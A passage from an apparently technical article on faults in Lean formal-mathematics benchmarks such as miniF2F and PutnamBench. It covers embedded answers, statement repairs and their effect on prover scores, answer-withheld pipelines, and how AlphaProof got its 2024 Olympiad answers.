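Han and colleagues instead break the trusted theorem into several smaller theorems, which they call shadows. A new translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. For the 1983 Olympiad problem about the sides of a triangle, one shadow could be the inequality and another the condition for equality. A translation that dropped the equality condition would then fail because it wouldn't imply the second shadow. The method agreed with experts on 98.8% of translations, compared with 80.6% for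 BEq+.

All these tests depend on the trusted statement being correct. If it contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes and a correct one fails. Han and colleagues withdrew one of their own problems after finding an error in its trusted statement.

### Checking by two experts

Some teams have two experts examine every statement independently to guard against one person's mistakes. Liu, Yin and colleagues did this and repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F and about 20 in FIMO. In *ReForm* (2025), two experts compared each of the 859 statements in miniF2F and ProofNet with the original problem, and a senior expert settled any disagreement.

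Even this procedure leaves errors. *Fyan* (2026) reports that rechecking the *ReForm* labels reversed a comparison between two AI judges. Under the original labels, only the first judge was right on 22 of 300 statements, and only the second was right on 45. With the corrected labels, the figures became 43 and 24.

Li and colleagues also reviewed the human labels on 471 pairs of statements marked as equivalent, and changed 102. The researchers in both reviews had a stake in the result. *Fyan* had introduced the judge that benefited, and Li and colleagues re-examined most of the 102 pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. They also asked a slightly different question from the original experts, who had compared each translation with the English. Even so, these reviews suggest that experts often disagree about what counts as a faithful translation.

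### Writing the proof

A full formal proof shows that a statement is provable, which reading the statement cannot guarantee. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* provides such a proof for every problem in its corrected edition, and the review for that edition found 16 statements in the original that could not be proved.

Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, argue that every benchmark should come with formal proofs of its statements. They estimate that one person who knows Lean could write all the proofs for miniF2F in several months, although the proof of one 1985 Olympiad problem takes more than 1,200 lines. Because miniF2F lacked a full set of proofs, researchers were still finding unprovable statements in it four years after its release.

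If a hard problem has a very short formal proof, its formal statement is probably faulty. An AI prover's trivial proof exposed a weak formal version of Erdős problem 124 in this way. But a valid proof does not show that the statement is faithful to the original problem. The one-way theorem `imo_1962_p2` has a valid proof, and so does any theorem with contradictory hypotheses.

Developers do not always notice mistranslations. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a team that showcased its model's proof of an Olympiad shortlist problem. The formal statement included a false assumption, and the proof worked by deriving a contradiction from it. Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend that developers report the lengths of their proofs and how many problems Lean's automatic tactics solve alone. One such tactic, `linarith`, proves a PutnamBench theorem without help.

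A short proof may be legitimate if Lean's library already contains the main result, so it is only a reason to look more closely. A weakened statement can still need a long proof, so checking only the short proofs would miss some mistranslations.

### Why an embedded answer passes

These methods check whether a statement is false, trivial or different from a reference, but a theorem with the answer written into it is usually none of these. The table shows how each method would treat `divides_given`, the theorem that 1 is the only positive integer *n* for which *n* + 1 divides *n*² + 1.

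| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | No warning | The statement has no division or subtraction to guard |
| Counterexample search | Nothing found | The theorem is true |
| Contradiction search | Nothing found | There are no conflicting hypotheses |
| Back-translation | Match | The benchmark's English version also gives the answer |
| Equivalence test | Match | The trusted statement contains the same answer |
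| Full proof | Succeeds | The proof needs the same argument as the contest problem |

The fourth and fifth results depend on the benchmark. If its English version still reads "find all *n*", a careful judge could notice that the formal statement differs from it. An equivalence test could not detect this, even if the trusted statement withheld the answer, because Lean can compare that statement with another theorem only after someone fills the gap with {1}, which makes the two identical by definition.

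An AI reviewer may also have instructions to ignore the leak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give their reviewers a worked example that asks for the smallest *n* for which 1! · 2! · … · (*n* − 1)! is greater than (*n*!)². The Lean statement includes the answer, 8, and the example presents the statement as free of errors. They illustrate their check for unused variables with a similar case, a contest problem whose goal ends with the answer, 100. The checker flags a variable *n* that the statement never uses, but not the 100.

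### Going back to the original question

The most direct way to detect an embedded answer is to compare the goal with the question contestants received, as the annotators working for Liu, Yin and colleagues did. In the Olympiad tiling problem, the theorem can include 2025, which appears in the question, but should not include 2,112, which is the answer.

Checkers have to compare each Lean statement with the original contest problem, because the benchmark's English version may also give away the answer. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* provides two corrected versions of its benchmark. The simplified version adds the answer to the English problem wherever the Lean statement contains it, so the two match and comparing them won't reveal the leak. The competition version restores the original wording of the Olympiad and AMC problems and removes the answers from both the English and the Lean.

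This check needs no prover and works on a single problem. It shows that an answer has leaked, but not how much the leak helps.

### Blanking out the answer

A tester can measure how much an embedded answer helps by replacing it with a placeholder, rerunning the prover and seeing how far the score falls. This is easiest if the benchmark keeps each answer in a separate definition, as PutnamBench does and *Formal Conjectures* does for some problems.

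Liu, Yin and colleagues ran such a test on the 244 test problems in miniF2F. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 215 with the answers given, but 57 when it received the blanked statements and had to fill both gaps. Some of its proofs had used restated answers, which the researchers removed by hand.

In a third run, gpt-oss-120b found the answers first and wrote them into the statements, and Goedel-Prover-V2 then solved 201 problems. Most of the fall of 158 problems therefore came from asking the prover to fill two gaps at once, a format that Liu, Yin and colleagues believe it had not seen in training. Having to find the answers accounts for at most a small part of the fall. Even the difference between 215 and 201 does not measure that part exactly, because the researchers had also repaired some of the statements.

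A blanking test needs a run in which another model supplies the answers. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a prover relied on the given answers or does worse only because the format is unfamiliar.

A benchmark can still contain leaks even if scores fall only slightly when answers are removed. A version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 74.2% on the simplified edition of miniF2F and 72.5% on the competition edition, but only the Olympiad and AMC problems differ between the two, so many answers remained in place. Removing answers also has little effect on the score of a system that can easily find them itself.

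Once the answer is blank, a tester can also try wrong answers to look for weakened statements. Lin and colleagues observe that when a problem has a single answer, a faithful translation should be provable only with that answer. The theorem that *x*² − 2*x* + 1 is never below 0 is not a faithful translation of "find the minimum", because Lean also accepts a proof with −5 in place of 0.

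## How much do scores change when answers are withheld or statements repaired?

Withholding an answer makes a formal problem harder, but repairing a faulty statement can lower or raise a score. A prover may fail once the missing half of a goal is restored, or succeed once an impossible problem is corrected. In tests on miniF2F, repairs lowered the scores of provers from 2025 by 5 to 10 percentage points. Withholding the answers lowered scores by about 6 points when a language model found the answers first, and by most of their value when the prover had to find both the answer and the proof itself.

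### Two repaired editions of miniF2F

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* presents two corrected editions of the benchmark, for which a team of reviewers changed more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. The simplified edition keeps the answers in the statements. The competition edition leaves a blank in the Lean file wherever Olympiad contestants had to find an answer, and it lists all the options in the goal of each AMC question.

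The reviewers ran five open provers on each version, with 32 attempts per problem. These are the scores on the test half:

| Prover | Original | Repaired, answers left in | Competition edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
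| Goedel-Prover-V2 (small version) | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The repairs lowered the scores by 5.3 to 9.8 points, and the competition edition lowered them by another 1.7 to 3.7. The falls on the validation half were similar, at 5.0 to 9.1 points and then 0.4 to 4.5. Every prover's score fell at both steps on both halves, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The second step probably understates how much scores fall when answers are withheld, because many answers stay in place and a list of options leaves the prover only a few candidates. A prover could also fill some of the gaps with restated answers, and the reviewers describe no check that would reject them.

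In the competition edition, scores fell most on the Olympiad problems. The two strongest provers solved only about half as many of these as in the original. Scores on the AIME problems stayed almost the same because the reviewers had changed few of them.

### Where the lost problems were

The reviewers also sorted many of the faulty statements by type. They called a statement "simplified" if, for example, it had a helpful extra assumption, and "excessively simplified" if the translator had significantly changed the goal. The table shows how many problems of each type Goedel-Prover-V2 solved before and after the repairs, with the answers still in place. The row for all other problems was calculated by subtraction, assuming that no problem belongs to two groups.

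| Type of statement in the original | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 0 → 1 of 3 | 0 → 8 of 13 |
| Simplified | 38 → 35 of 48 | 37 → 33 of 40 |
| Excessively simplified | 31 → 19 of 36 | 42 → 36 of 45 |
| All others | 135 → 135 of 157 | 121 → 104 of 146 |
| Total | 204 → 190 of 244 | 200 → 181 of 244 |

In the validation half, the three named groups account for the entire drop, and the excessively simplified statements account for most of it. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, went from solving 26 of those 36 problems to solving 7.

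The result on the test half is harder to explain. Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 10 of the simplified problems there and gained 8 that had been impossible, a net loss of 2. The other 17 losses were among problems outside the reviewers' groups. The reviewers had reworded many of those too, since the groups contain only 185 of the 300 or more statements they changed. The new wording may have made these problems harder for the prover, or it may have been unlucky in its 32 attempts. By the same calculation, the other four provers lost between one and nine problems outside the groups.

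### Repairs that add work

Some of the repairs do more than restore the original difficulty. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of

$$\frac{1}{u-29} + \frac{1}{u-45} = \frac{2}{u-69}, \quad \text{where } u = x^2 - 10x$$

which is *x* = 13. The original Lean statement assumed that none of the three denominators is zero. The reviewers removed these assumptions because the English problem does not mention them. But contestants may take them for granted, since the equation would otherwise make no sense. In Lean, where dividing by zero gives zero, the prover now has to rule out each case separately.

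Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve *y* = *x*² meets the line *x* + *y* = 1. The original statement gave the points coordinates (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), listed the equations they satisfy, and asked for a proof that

$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2 + (b-d)^2} = \sqrt{10}$$

The reviewers classed this as excessively simplified. Their repair defines the curve and the line as sets of points in Lean's Euclidean plane and requires the prover to find the distance between the points where they meet. A pupil would have to write down the distance formula, so the repair restores a step. But it also requires the prover to know how Lean's library handles planes and distances, which a pupil doesn't need to know. If many of the excessively simplified statements resemble this one, part of the fall in scores is due to unfamiliar definitions.

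A change of notation may be enough to make provers fail. The original statement of one AMC question wrote logarithms to several bases as quotients of natural logarithms. The reviewers replaced these with Lean's function for a logarithm to a given base, and the three provers they mention all failed on the new version. Lean's library defines that function as the same quotient, so unfolding the definition recovers the original statement.

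The repaired editions also have faults. For the same logarithm question, the options in English include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the Lean goal printed in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem remains provable because the right answer, 2, is on both lists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report eight certified faults in each edition, including three counterexamples. But the reviewers say they have a Lean proof of every theorem, which is impossible if any theorem has a counterexample. Either the two teams examined different releases or one of them is mistaken.

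### When the system also has to translate

The reviewers ran a second experiment that started from the English problems. A translation model had up to 128 attempts to write the Lean statement, and a prover then had 32 attempts to prove it. The lenient score counts every proof that Lean accepts, while the strict score, which the reviewers call the Olympiad setting, excludes proofs of excessively simplified versions of the problem. The best results on the test half came from pairing Kimina's translation model with Goedel-Prover-V2.

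| Edition | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Repaired, answers left in | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Competition | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original edition, more than a third of the proofs Lean accepted received no credit under the strict rule. A team that counted only what Lean accepted would have missed this. The abstract of *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* describes a rise from 40% to 70% after the repairs, but no pair of models improved that much, and the best pair gained about 20 points.

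Clearer English explains some of the gain. One original problem defined a number as an infinite nested square root written with dots, and Kimina's model failed to translate it. The model succeeded after the reviewers replaced the dots with a rule for getting each step from the previous one. The repaired English also includes the answers, which is probably another reason for the gain. A translation that contains the answer now matches the problem, whereas before it could count as a simplification.

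The strict rule can also penalise a system for finding the answer itself. OpenAI's o4-mini received a 1960 Olympiad problem without its answer, worked out the solution and wrote it into the Lean theorem as the goal. The reviewers gave it no credit, reasoning that it had made the theorem easier to prove.

### Finding the answer before proving it

Liu, Yin and colleagues turned the same move into a method. Their open-source system, Discover and Prove, takes an expert's Lean statement with a gap for the answer and fills the gap before the prover sees it:

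1. The language model gpt-oss-120b reads the English problem and writes a full solution.
2. The model then checks this solution line by line and lists any errors or gaps, without trying to fix them.
3. If it finds any, it revises the solution and checks again, up to 30 times. If no version passes, the system uses an unchecked answer.
4. The model copies the answer into the Lean file and changes nothing else.
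5. Goedel-Prover-V2, in its larger version, makes 32 attempts to prove the completed theorem.

A wrong answer at step 4 usually produces a false theorem, which the prover cannot prove. For the tests, Liu, Yin and colleagues had experts prepare answer-withheld editions of two older benchmarks, miniF2F-Hard and FIMO-Hard. PutnamBench and CombiBench already had this form. The table compares the full system with Goedel-Prover-V2, which was given the answers.

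| Test set | Problems | Solved, answers given | Solved, answers withheld | Answer problems solved with answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 36 | 19 of 340 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 of 45 |
| miniF2F, test half | 244 | 215 | 201 | 168 of 197 |
| FIMO | 149 | 4 | 3 | 0 of 70 |

PutnamBench offers the fairest comparison, because both forms use the same Lean theorem. In miniF2F and FIMO, the experts also repaired about 35 faulty statements and had to move all of FIMO from an older version of Lean. These changes may explain some of the score difference on those two sets.

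Wrong answers probably don't account for all seven of the problems lost on PutnamBench. The language model found 293 of the 340 answers and missed 14%. If about half of the 43 problems solved with answers given were ones that ask for an answer, as in the benchmark as a whole, wrong answers would account for about three of the losses. Luck in the prover's attempts could account for the rest. With answers withheld, the system solved 5.6% of the problems that ask for an answer and 5.3% of those that ask only for a proof, so having to find an answer made little difference to its success rate.

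The language model did better on hard problems when it checked its own work. Without the checks, it found 265 of the PutnamBench answers, and the system solved 32 problems instead of 36. With ten rounds of checking, it found 292 answers, almost as many as with 30. On FIMO, the checks cut the number of failures due to arithmetic slips from nine to four. They did not help when the model had misread the question, as in a 2010 Olympiad problem where it invented an operation that is not in the rules. The checks may have done slight harm on the easier sets, since the system solved one more CombiBench problem and three more miniF2F problems without them.

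### Asking for the answer and the proof together

Goedel-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F fell sharply when the model had to supply both the answer and the proof, a format it had probably not seen in training. Liu, Yin and colleagues also had a language model find the answer and write it into the Lean file in a single step, without first solving the problem in English, but this did no better.

| Arrangement | miniF2F-Hard (244) | PutnamBench (660) |
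|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in English, then prove | 201 | 36 |
| Prover fills both gaps | 57 | 23 |
| Model finds and inserts the answer in one step | 38 | 19 |

The miniF2F counts make the two weaker arrangements look better than they are, because about 47 of the 244 problems require only a proof, not an answer. The full system solved 33 of these. If the prover solved about as many when it had to supply both answers and proofs, only about 24 of its 57 successes were on problems that required an answer.

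Restated answers were frequent in both of these arrangements, and the counts already exclude them. For example, the prover copied its answer from the theorem for a shortlist problem from the 2009 Olympiad.

Discover and Prove appears to be the first system to solve more than a handful of problems in PutnamBench's answer-withheld form. Liu, Yin and colleagues describe it as the first to solve any, but Sun and colleagues credit an earlier system, the formal problem-solving framework, with solving one. Sun and colleagues' own result, 17 of 346, used the same prover and number of attempts as Discover and Prove but a different language model, so the two results support each other.

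The improvement on CombiBench is smaller than the abstract of *Discover and Prove* suggests. The abstract says that the system raised the record from 7 problems to 10, but the earlier record-holder solved 7 with 16 attempts per problem and 8 with 32. The version of Discover and Prove without self-checking solved 10 with 32 attempts. Only one or two of the problems that Discover and Prove solved had an answer to find.

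### When a repair raises the score

Repairs can also make an unprovable problem provable. One miniF2F exercise gives the equation *r*<sup>1/3</sup> + 1/*r*<sup>1/3</sup> = 3 and requires a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Lean's power function follows a convention from complex analysis, under which (−8)<sup>1/3</sup> is 1. A negative *r* can therefore satisfy the equation in Lean, even though *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is then negative and cannot be 5778. After the reviewers used the school definition of the cube root, Kimina's prover solved the problem.

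Of the 244 statements in the original test half, 13 were impossible, so no prover could legitimately score above 94.7%. After the reviewers repaired those 13 statements, the five provers each solved between 4 and 8 of them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured this effect separately by correcting 20 unprovable statements from four benchmarks by hand and running two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is small, so a result of 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. But the corrections could only raise the scores, since unprovable statements always score zero.

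On ProofNet, scores fell instead. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower on ProofNet#, a hand-corrected edition, than on the original. Their checkers had found five counterexamples in the original and one in ProofNet#, so the corrections had made some impossible problems possible. That should have raised scores, but the repairs to weakened statements evidently lowered them by more. The two effects can also cancel, as they nearly did among the faulty test problems that the miniF2F reviewers had classified, so a benchmark's overall score may barely change even though many individual results do.

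### Old problems and remembered answers

Most of these tests use contest problems that have been public for years, so a model may remember the answers instead of finding them. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs for its problems. The lack of formal proofs protects a test of writing Lean proofs better than a test of finding answers, since the answers were already in print.

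The 2026 contest problems that Sun and colleagues used are a better test because they are newer than the models' training data. GPT-5.4 found 91% of the answers to these problems, compared with 88% for the old Putnam problems. Putnam problems are harder, so memory may still have helped there, but the model can clearly find answers it has not seen. In Apex, the hardest group, it found only 7 of the 12 answers, and the system proved none of them.

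Memorized proofs could also exaggerate the effect of repairs. Researchers often train on the validation half of miniF2F, and a prover that has learned proofs of the old statements loses that advantage when the statements change. All five provers lost a larger share of the excessively simplified problems in the validation half than in the test half. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell by 33 percentage points on those in the validation half and 13 on those in the test half. Training on the old statements would produce this pattern, but so could a difference between the two groups of problems.

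Repairing the statements also changed translation models' scores. Experts judged that Kimina's model translated 88.1% of the original test problems correctly on its first attempt, but only 79.5% of the repaired ones. The general-purpose o4-mini improved from 46.3% to 51.6%. The reviewers suspect that the specialised models had seen the original benchmark in training.

### What the leading provers were given

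The prover in the answer-withheld experiments is far weaker than today's best. Logical Intelligence reports that in December 2025 the PutnamBench record was 462 of 660 problems before its own prover, Aleph, solved 637 of 672. Aleph later solved 668, and then all 672 in August 2026. The table lists the leading results with what is known about the answers.

| System | Result | Did the prover receive the answers? |
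|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 672 of 672 on PutnamBench | Probably; the company does not say |
| AxiomProver | 12 of 12 on the 2025 Putnam | Unclear; the company does not say |
| Axiom Prover | 264 problems on Lean's public leaderboard | Mostly yes |
| Discover and Prove | 19 of 340 PutnamBench answer problems | No |
| Sun and colleagues' system | 17 of 346 PutnamBench answer problems | No |

Nearly every entry on the PutnamBench leaderboard is given the answers, so Aleph probably was too. It also benefited from repairs to 28 of the Lean statements. While working on the problems, Aleph found that these statements did not match the English and proposed corrections. Logical Intelligence checked the corrections by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted them all. Earlier provers were tested on the uncorrected versions, so their scores are not strictly comparable with Aleph's.

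The gap between 672 and 19 does not show that withholding the answers would greatly lower Aleph's score, because Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 43 problems even with the answers. GPT-5.4 found the answers to 303 of the 346 answer problems, which allows a rough estimate for Aleph. If Aleph had received those answers instead of the official ones and proved every theorem that was then true, it would have solved 629 of 672 problems, or 94%. A newer language model might find more answers, and Aleph could also reject some wrong answers by proving that they are wrong.

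The only direct evidence about stronger provers comes from a very small test. Liu, Yin and colleagues replaced both parts of their system, using GPT-5 to find the answers and Harmonic's Aristotle to prove them. This combination solved three of five sampled problems from PutnamBench, three of five from CombiBench, all five from miniF2F and two of five from FIMO. The samples are too small for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that the low scores above are due more to the prover than to the missing answers.

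AxiomProver's perfect score on the 2025 Putnam is harder to classify. At least four of the twelve problems ask for an answer, and Axiom does not say in its commentary who wrote the Lean statements or whether they included the answers. Having the answer would have saved work on one problem, which asks for the smallest *k* for which 2,025 *k*-by-*k* matrices can be arranged in a circle so that two different matrices commute exactly when they are neighbours. One of Axiom's mathematicians found a construction with *k* = 2025 and suspected that the answer grows with the number of matrices. Another ruled out 2 and guessed 3, which is correct. Neither found a general construction for *k* = 3. A prover that had the answer would have avoided the first mathematician's false start, but it would still have needed the construction, and checking that construction took up most of the Lean proof.

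Knowing the answer helps much less with another of the four problems. It describes a game and asks which of two players can force a win, so a prover can try both answers. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's collection of its Lean proofs, lists 1,333 lines for this problem and a running time of 165 minutes.

Lean's public leaderboard mostly contains known theorems, and the statements include the results. One entry is to prove that there are 230 space groups, the possible symmetry types of a crystal, and another is to prove that the boundary of the Mandelbrot set has dimension 2. Supplying the result is reasonable here, because the benchmark tests how well systems formalise known mathematics. A few entries require the prover to construct something. In one that Axiom Prover has solved, the prover must supply a system of complex coordinates for the six-dimensional sphere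 and then prove that the coordinates fit together properly. There is no risk here of a prover passing by restating the question as its answer, because any system that passes the second step is valid.

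## Was AlphaProof told the answers at the 2024 Olympiad?

AlphaProof was not told the answers. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, but a language model proposed the answers and AlphaProof proved them. The Lean proofs that Google DeepMind published have the answers written into the theorems, so it was reasonable to suspect that AlphaProof had been given them.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest.

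### The 2 in the theorem

Problem 6 concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. Such a function is "aquaesulian" if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \quad \text{or} \quad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)$$

In the wording printed by Evan Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 notes*, contestants had to show that some integer *c* limits how many different values *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take, whichever aquaesulian function *f* is. They also had to "find the smallest possible value of *c*". With some names changed, this is the theorem that AlphaProof's published solution proves:

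```
theorem problem_6
  (Aquaesulian : (ℚ → ℚ) → Prop)
  (meaning : ∀ f, Aquaesulian f ↔
    ∀ u v, f (u + f v) = f u + v ∨ f (f u + v) = u + f v) :
  IsLeast {(c : ℤ) | ∀ f, Aquaesulian f →
    {(f q + f (-q)) | (q : ℚ)}.Finite ∧
    {(f q + f (-q)) | (q : ℚ)}.ncard ≤ c} 2
```

The formal goal is to prove that 2 is the smallest limit that works, but the English problem never mentions 2. A commenter on Manifold, a prediction-market site, pointed this out and argued that translating the problem this way had already completed a substantial part of the model's task. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing how the result would affect a bet, extended the argument to all three problems AlphaProof solved.

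If people had supplied the answer, 2, the leak would have been serious. The obvious aquaesulian function is *f*(*x*) = *x*, for which *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is always 0, so a solver might guess that the limit is 1. A less obvious one is *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down to a whole number. For this function the sum is 0 when *r* is an integer and −2 when it is not. A solver who knew the answer would know that the sum takes two values for some aquaesulian function, and that looking for a function with three is pointless.

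But the published file is the finished solution, so all its gaps have been filled. It contains the whole proof too, and nobody took that as a sign that people had given AlphaProof the proof. The file alone can't show which parts were blank at the start. It came from several hands:

| Part of the published file | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|
| The definition and the conditions | People |
| The answer, 2 | A language model |
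| The proof | AlphaProof |
| Comments explaining the proof | Lean experts, afterwards |

### The evidence that nobody supplied the answers

Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that AlphaProof had solved its problems "by determining the answer and proving it was correct". The company was more explicit on its page of Lean solutions, where it wrote that people formalised the statements but the answers in them "were generated and formalized by the agent". Myers's thread on the 2025 problems quotes this passage.

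Lean users had raised the question on the day of the announcement. Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, posted the news on the Lean community's chat server in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Within half an hour, Heather Macbeth asked whether people had provided the answers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that they had not: "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Floris van Doorn then wrote out Problem 1 with an underscore in place of the answer and asked whether AlphaProof had been given something like that, and Wieser confirmed that it had.

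Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, gave a similar account on Twitter. He wrote that the program "wasn't told what to prove". It generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, eliminated many with simple counterexamples, and worked on the few that were left. After others on LessWrong pointed to this account, the commenter there marked the comment as probably retracted but said they were still confused.

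The technical details came out in *Nature* in November 2025. A reader quoted the relevant passage in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread started by Wieser (2025). The team had asked the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model for hundreds of candidate answers, letting it run Python programs and giving it some hand-written examples to follow. The candidates included the right answer to all four problems that needed one (1, 2, 5 and 6). AlphaProof then proved the answers to Problems 1, 2 and 6, but found no proof for Problem 5, about the hidden monsters.

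In one sense, the prover did receive the answers, but from another AI model, Gemini. The announcement's credits list "final answer determination" among the informal systems and name separate leaders for it. Because Gemini found the answers, the 2024 result doesn't show how good AlphaProof's proof search is at finding them. The combined system started without the answers, which is what matters for a comparison with contestants.

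Most of this evidence comes from Google DeepMind or people who worked with it, and outsiders could not rerun the system. But the accounts agree, and they are plausible. The three answers are the even integers, the pair (1, 1) and the number 2, which are easy to guess, and a model that makes hundreds of guesses needs only one to be right.

### Generate, refute and prove

Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, the following sum is a multiple of *n*:

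$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \cdots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

Van Doorn's version, here in slightly different notation, leaves a blank after the equals sign:

```
theorem problem_1 :
  {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋} = _ :=
sorry
```

The system fills it as follows:

1. Gemini proposes candidates. Suppose that they include "all integers", "only 0" and "the even integers".
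2. Each candidate goes into the blank, which turns the question into a theorem that is either true or false.
3. AlphaProof tries both to prove each theorem and to disprove it. "All integers" is wrong because α = 1 fails at *n* = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. "Only 0" is wrong because it leaves out α = 2, for which the sum is always *n*(*n* + 1).
4. AlphaProof concentrates on the candidates that are left, here the even integers, until it finds a proof.

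The last step is much harder than the third. One direction is easy, because if α is an even integer 2*m*, the sum is *mn*(*n* + 1), a multiple of *n*. The other direction requires ruling out every other real number. Any α is an even integer plus a remainder β that is greater than −1 and at most 1. Subtracting the even integer changes the sum by a multiple of *n*, so if α has the required property, β does too.

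- If β is 1, it fails at *n* = 2, as above.
- If β is between 0 and 1, let *n* be the first whole number for which *n*β is at least 1. Every earlier term rounds down to 0 and the last one to 1. The sum is 1, which is not a multiple of *n* because *n* is at least 2.
- If β is between −1 and 0, let *n* be the first whole number for which *n*β is below −1. Every earlier term rounds down to −1 and the last one to −2. The sum is −(*n* + 1), which is not a multiple of *n* either.

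Only β = 0 remains, so α is an even integer.

A prover can often refute a claim about all numbers with just one number and a short calculation. Jason Rute recalled in Myers's thread that AlphaProof's disproofs "came in pretty fast", which left more time for the good candidates. AlphaProof had also practised disproving statements during training. A version of Gemini had created its training problems by translating about a million questions into Lean, often in several ways. Some translations were wrong and produced false theorems, which were still useful as exercises in disproof.

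Problem 6 is an exception, because refuting a wrong answer there can take as much work as solving the problem. The candidate 0 is easy to refute, since *f*(*x*) = *x* gives one value. But AlphaProof would need to find a function with two values to refute 1, and to prove that a smaller limit works to refute 3, and these are the two halves of the solution. Quick counterexamples could not have reduced this list to a single answer, which fits Gowers's description of a shortlist.

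### Keeping the blank the right type

A candidate can also turn the theorem into a different kind of statement. Wieser mentioned "some elaborator tricks" that prevented this. The elaborator is the part of Lean that works out what each expression means and what type it has. In the thread started by AaronHu, Wieser gave the example of a system that simply pasted text into the blank, which could insert `Int`.

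The blank in Problem 1 must contain a set of real numbers, but a language model might write `Int` to mean "all integers", and in Lean `Int` is the name of a type. With `Int` on the right, Lean can treat the set on the left as a type too, and the theorem becomes a claim that two types are identical. The set on the left is the even integers, and there are as many of those as there are integers. Lean's axioms do not settle whether two different types of the same size are identical, so the theorem would be, as Wieser put it, "neither provable nor disprovable", and AlphaProof could search for ever. Stating next to the blank that it must contain a set of real numbers would rule out `Int`.

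A type check does not catch answers that only restate the problem, but that hardly matters here because "the even integers", (1, 1) and 2 are clearly genuine answers.

### What people did do

Google DeepMind had people write the Lean statements instead of using its own translation model. A wrong translation does little harm among millions of training problems, but at the Olympiad it could have kept the system from solving one of only six problems.

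AlphaProof could not have entered without the translations, but they spared it little of the mathematics in the problems it solved. The English versions of Problems 1 and 6 are already mostly formulas, and the translators could follow them almost symbol by symbol. The translation of Problem 6 uses `ncard`, which counts the elements of a set but returns 0 for an infinite set, so a function with infinitely many values would have passed as being within the limit. To preserve the problem's meaning, the translators also required the set to be finite.

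Problem 5 needed more modelling, because the translator had to define an attempt and a strategy. Myers commented in Wieser's thread that it would be easy to misstate the problem. But AlphaProof did not solve it, so any help from the translation did not add to the score.

The translators also turned definitions into hypotheses. In the theorem for Problem 6, `Aquaesulian` is an unknown property, and a hypothesis specifies which functions have it. The usual way to write this in Lean is as a separate definition before the theorem:

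```
def Aquaesulian (f : ℚ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ u v, f (u + f v) = f u + v ∨ f (f u + v) = u + f v
```

In his conventions, Myers objects to definitions "artificially converted into hypotheses" and names AlphaProof's 2024 entry as an example. He thinks a prover should be able to handle a file with several definitions, since people who use Lean for their own work will have such files.

Turning the definition into a hypothesis does not make the mathematics easier. The hypothesis fixes the property completely, so a proof of either version becomes a proof of the other after a substitution. The conversion puts the whole problem into one theorem, which is convenient for a system built to work that way. The risk is that a badly written hypothesis can contradict itself and make the theorem trivial, whereas a Lean definition cannot introduce a contradiction. The hypothesis in Problem 6 is safe because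 the property it describes plainly exists. The practice has continued in *MechMath* (2026), which prints a 2025 Olympiad problem with its central definition as a hypothesis.

AlphaProof's extra time was a much bigger departure from the contest than either of these choices. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. Buzzard asked, with a smile, whether a system that took so long still earned a silver medal.

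### The formal entries of 2025

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) and Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) report Lean results from the 2025 Olympiad. For both systems, as for AlphaProof, people wrote the statements and a language model proposed the answers.

| System | Who wrote the Lean statements | What proposed the answers | Problems solved, including geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
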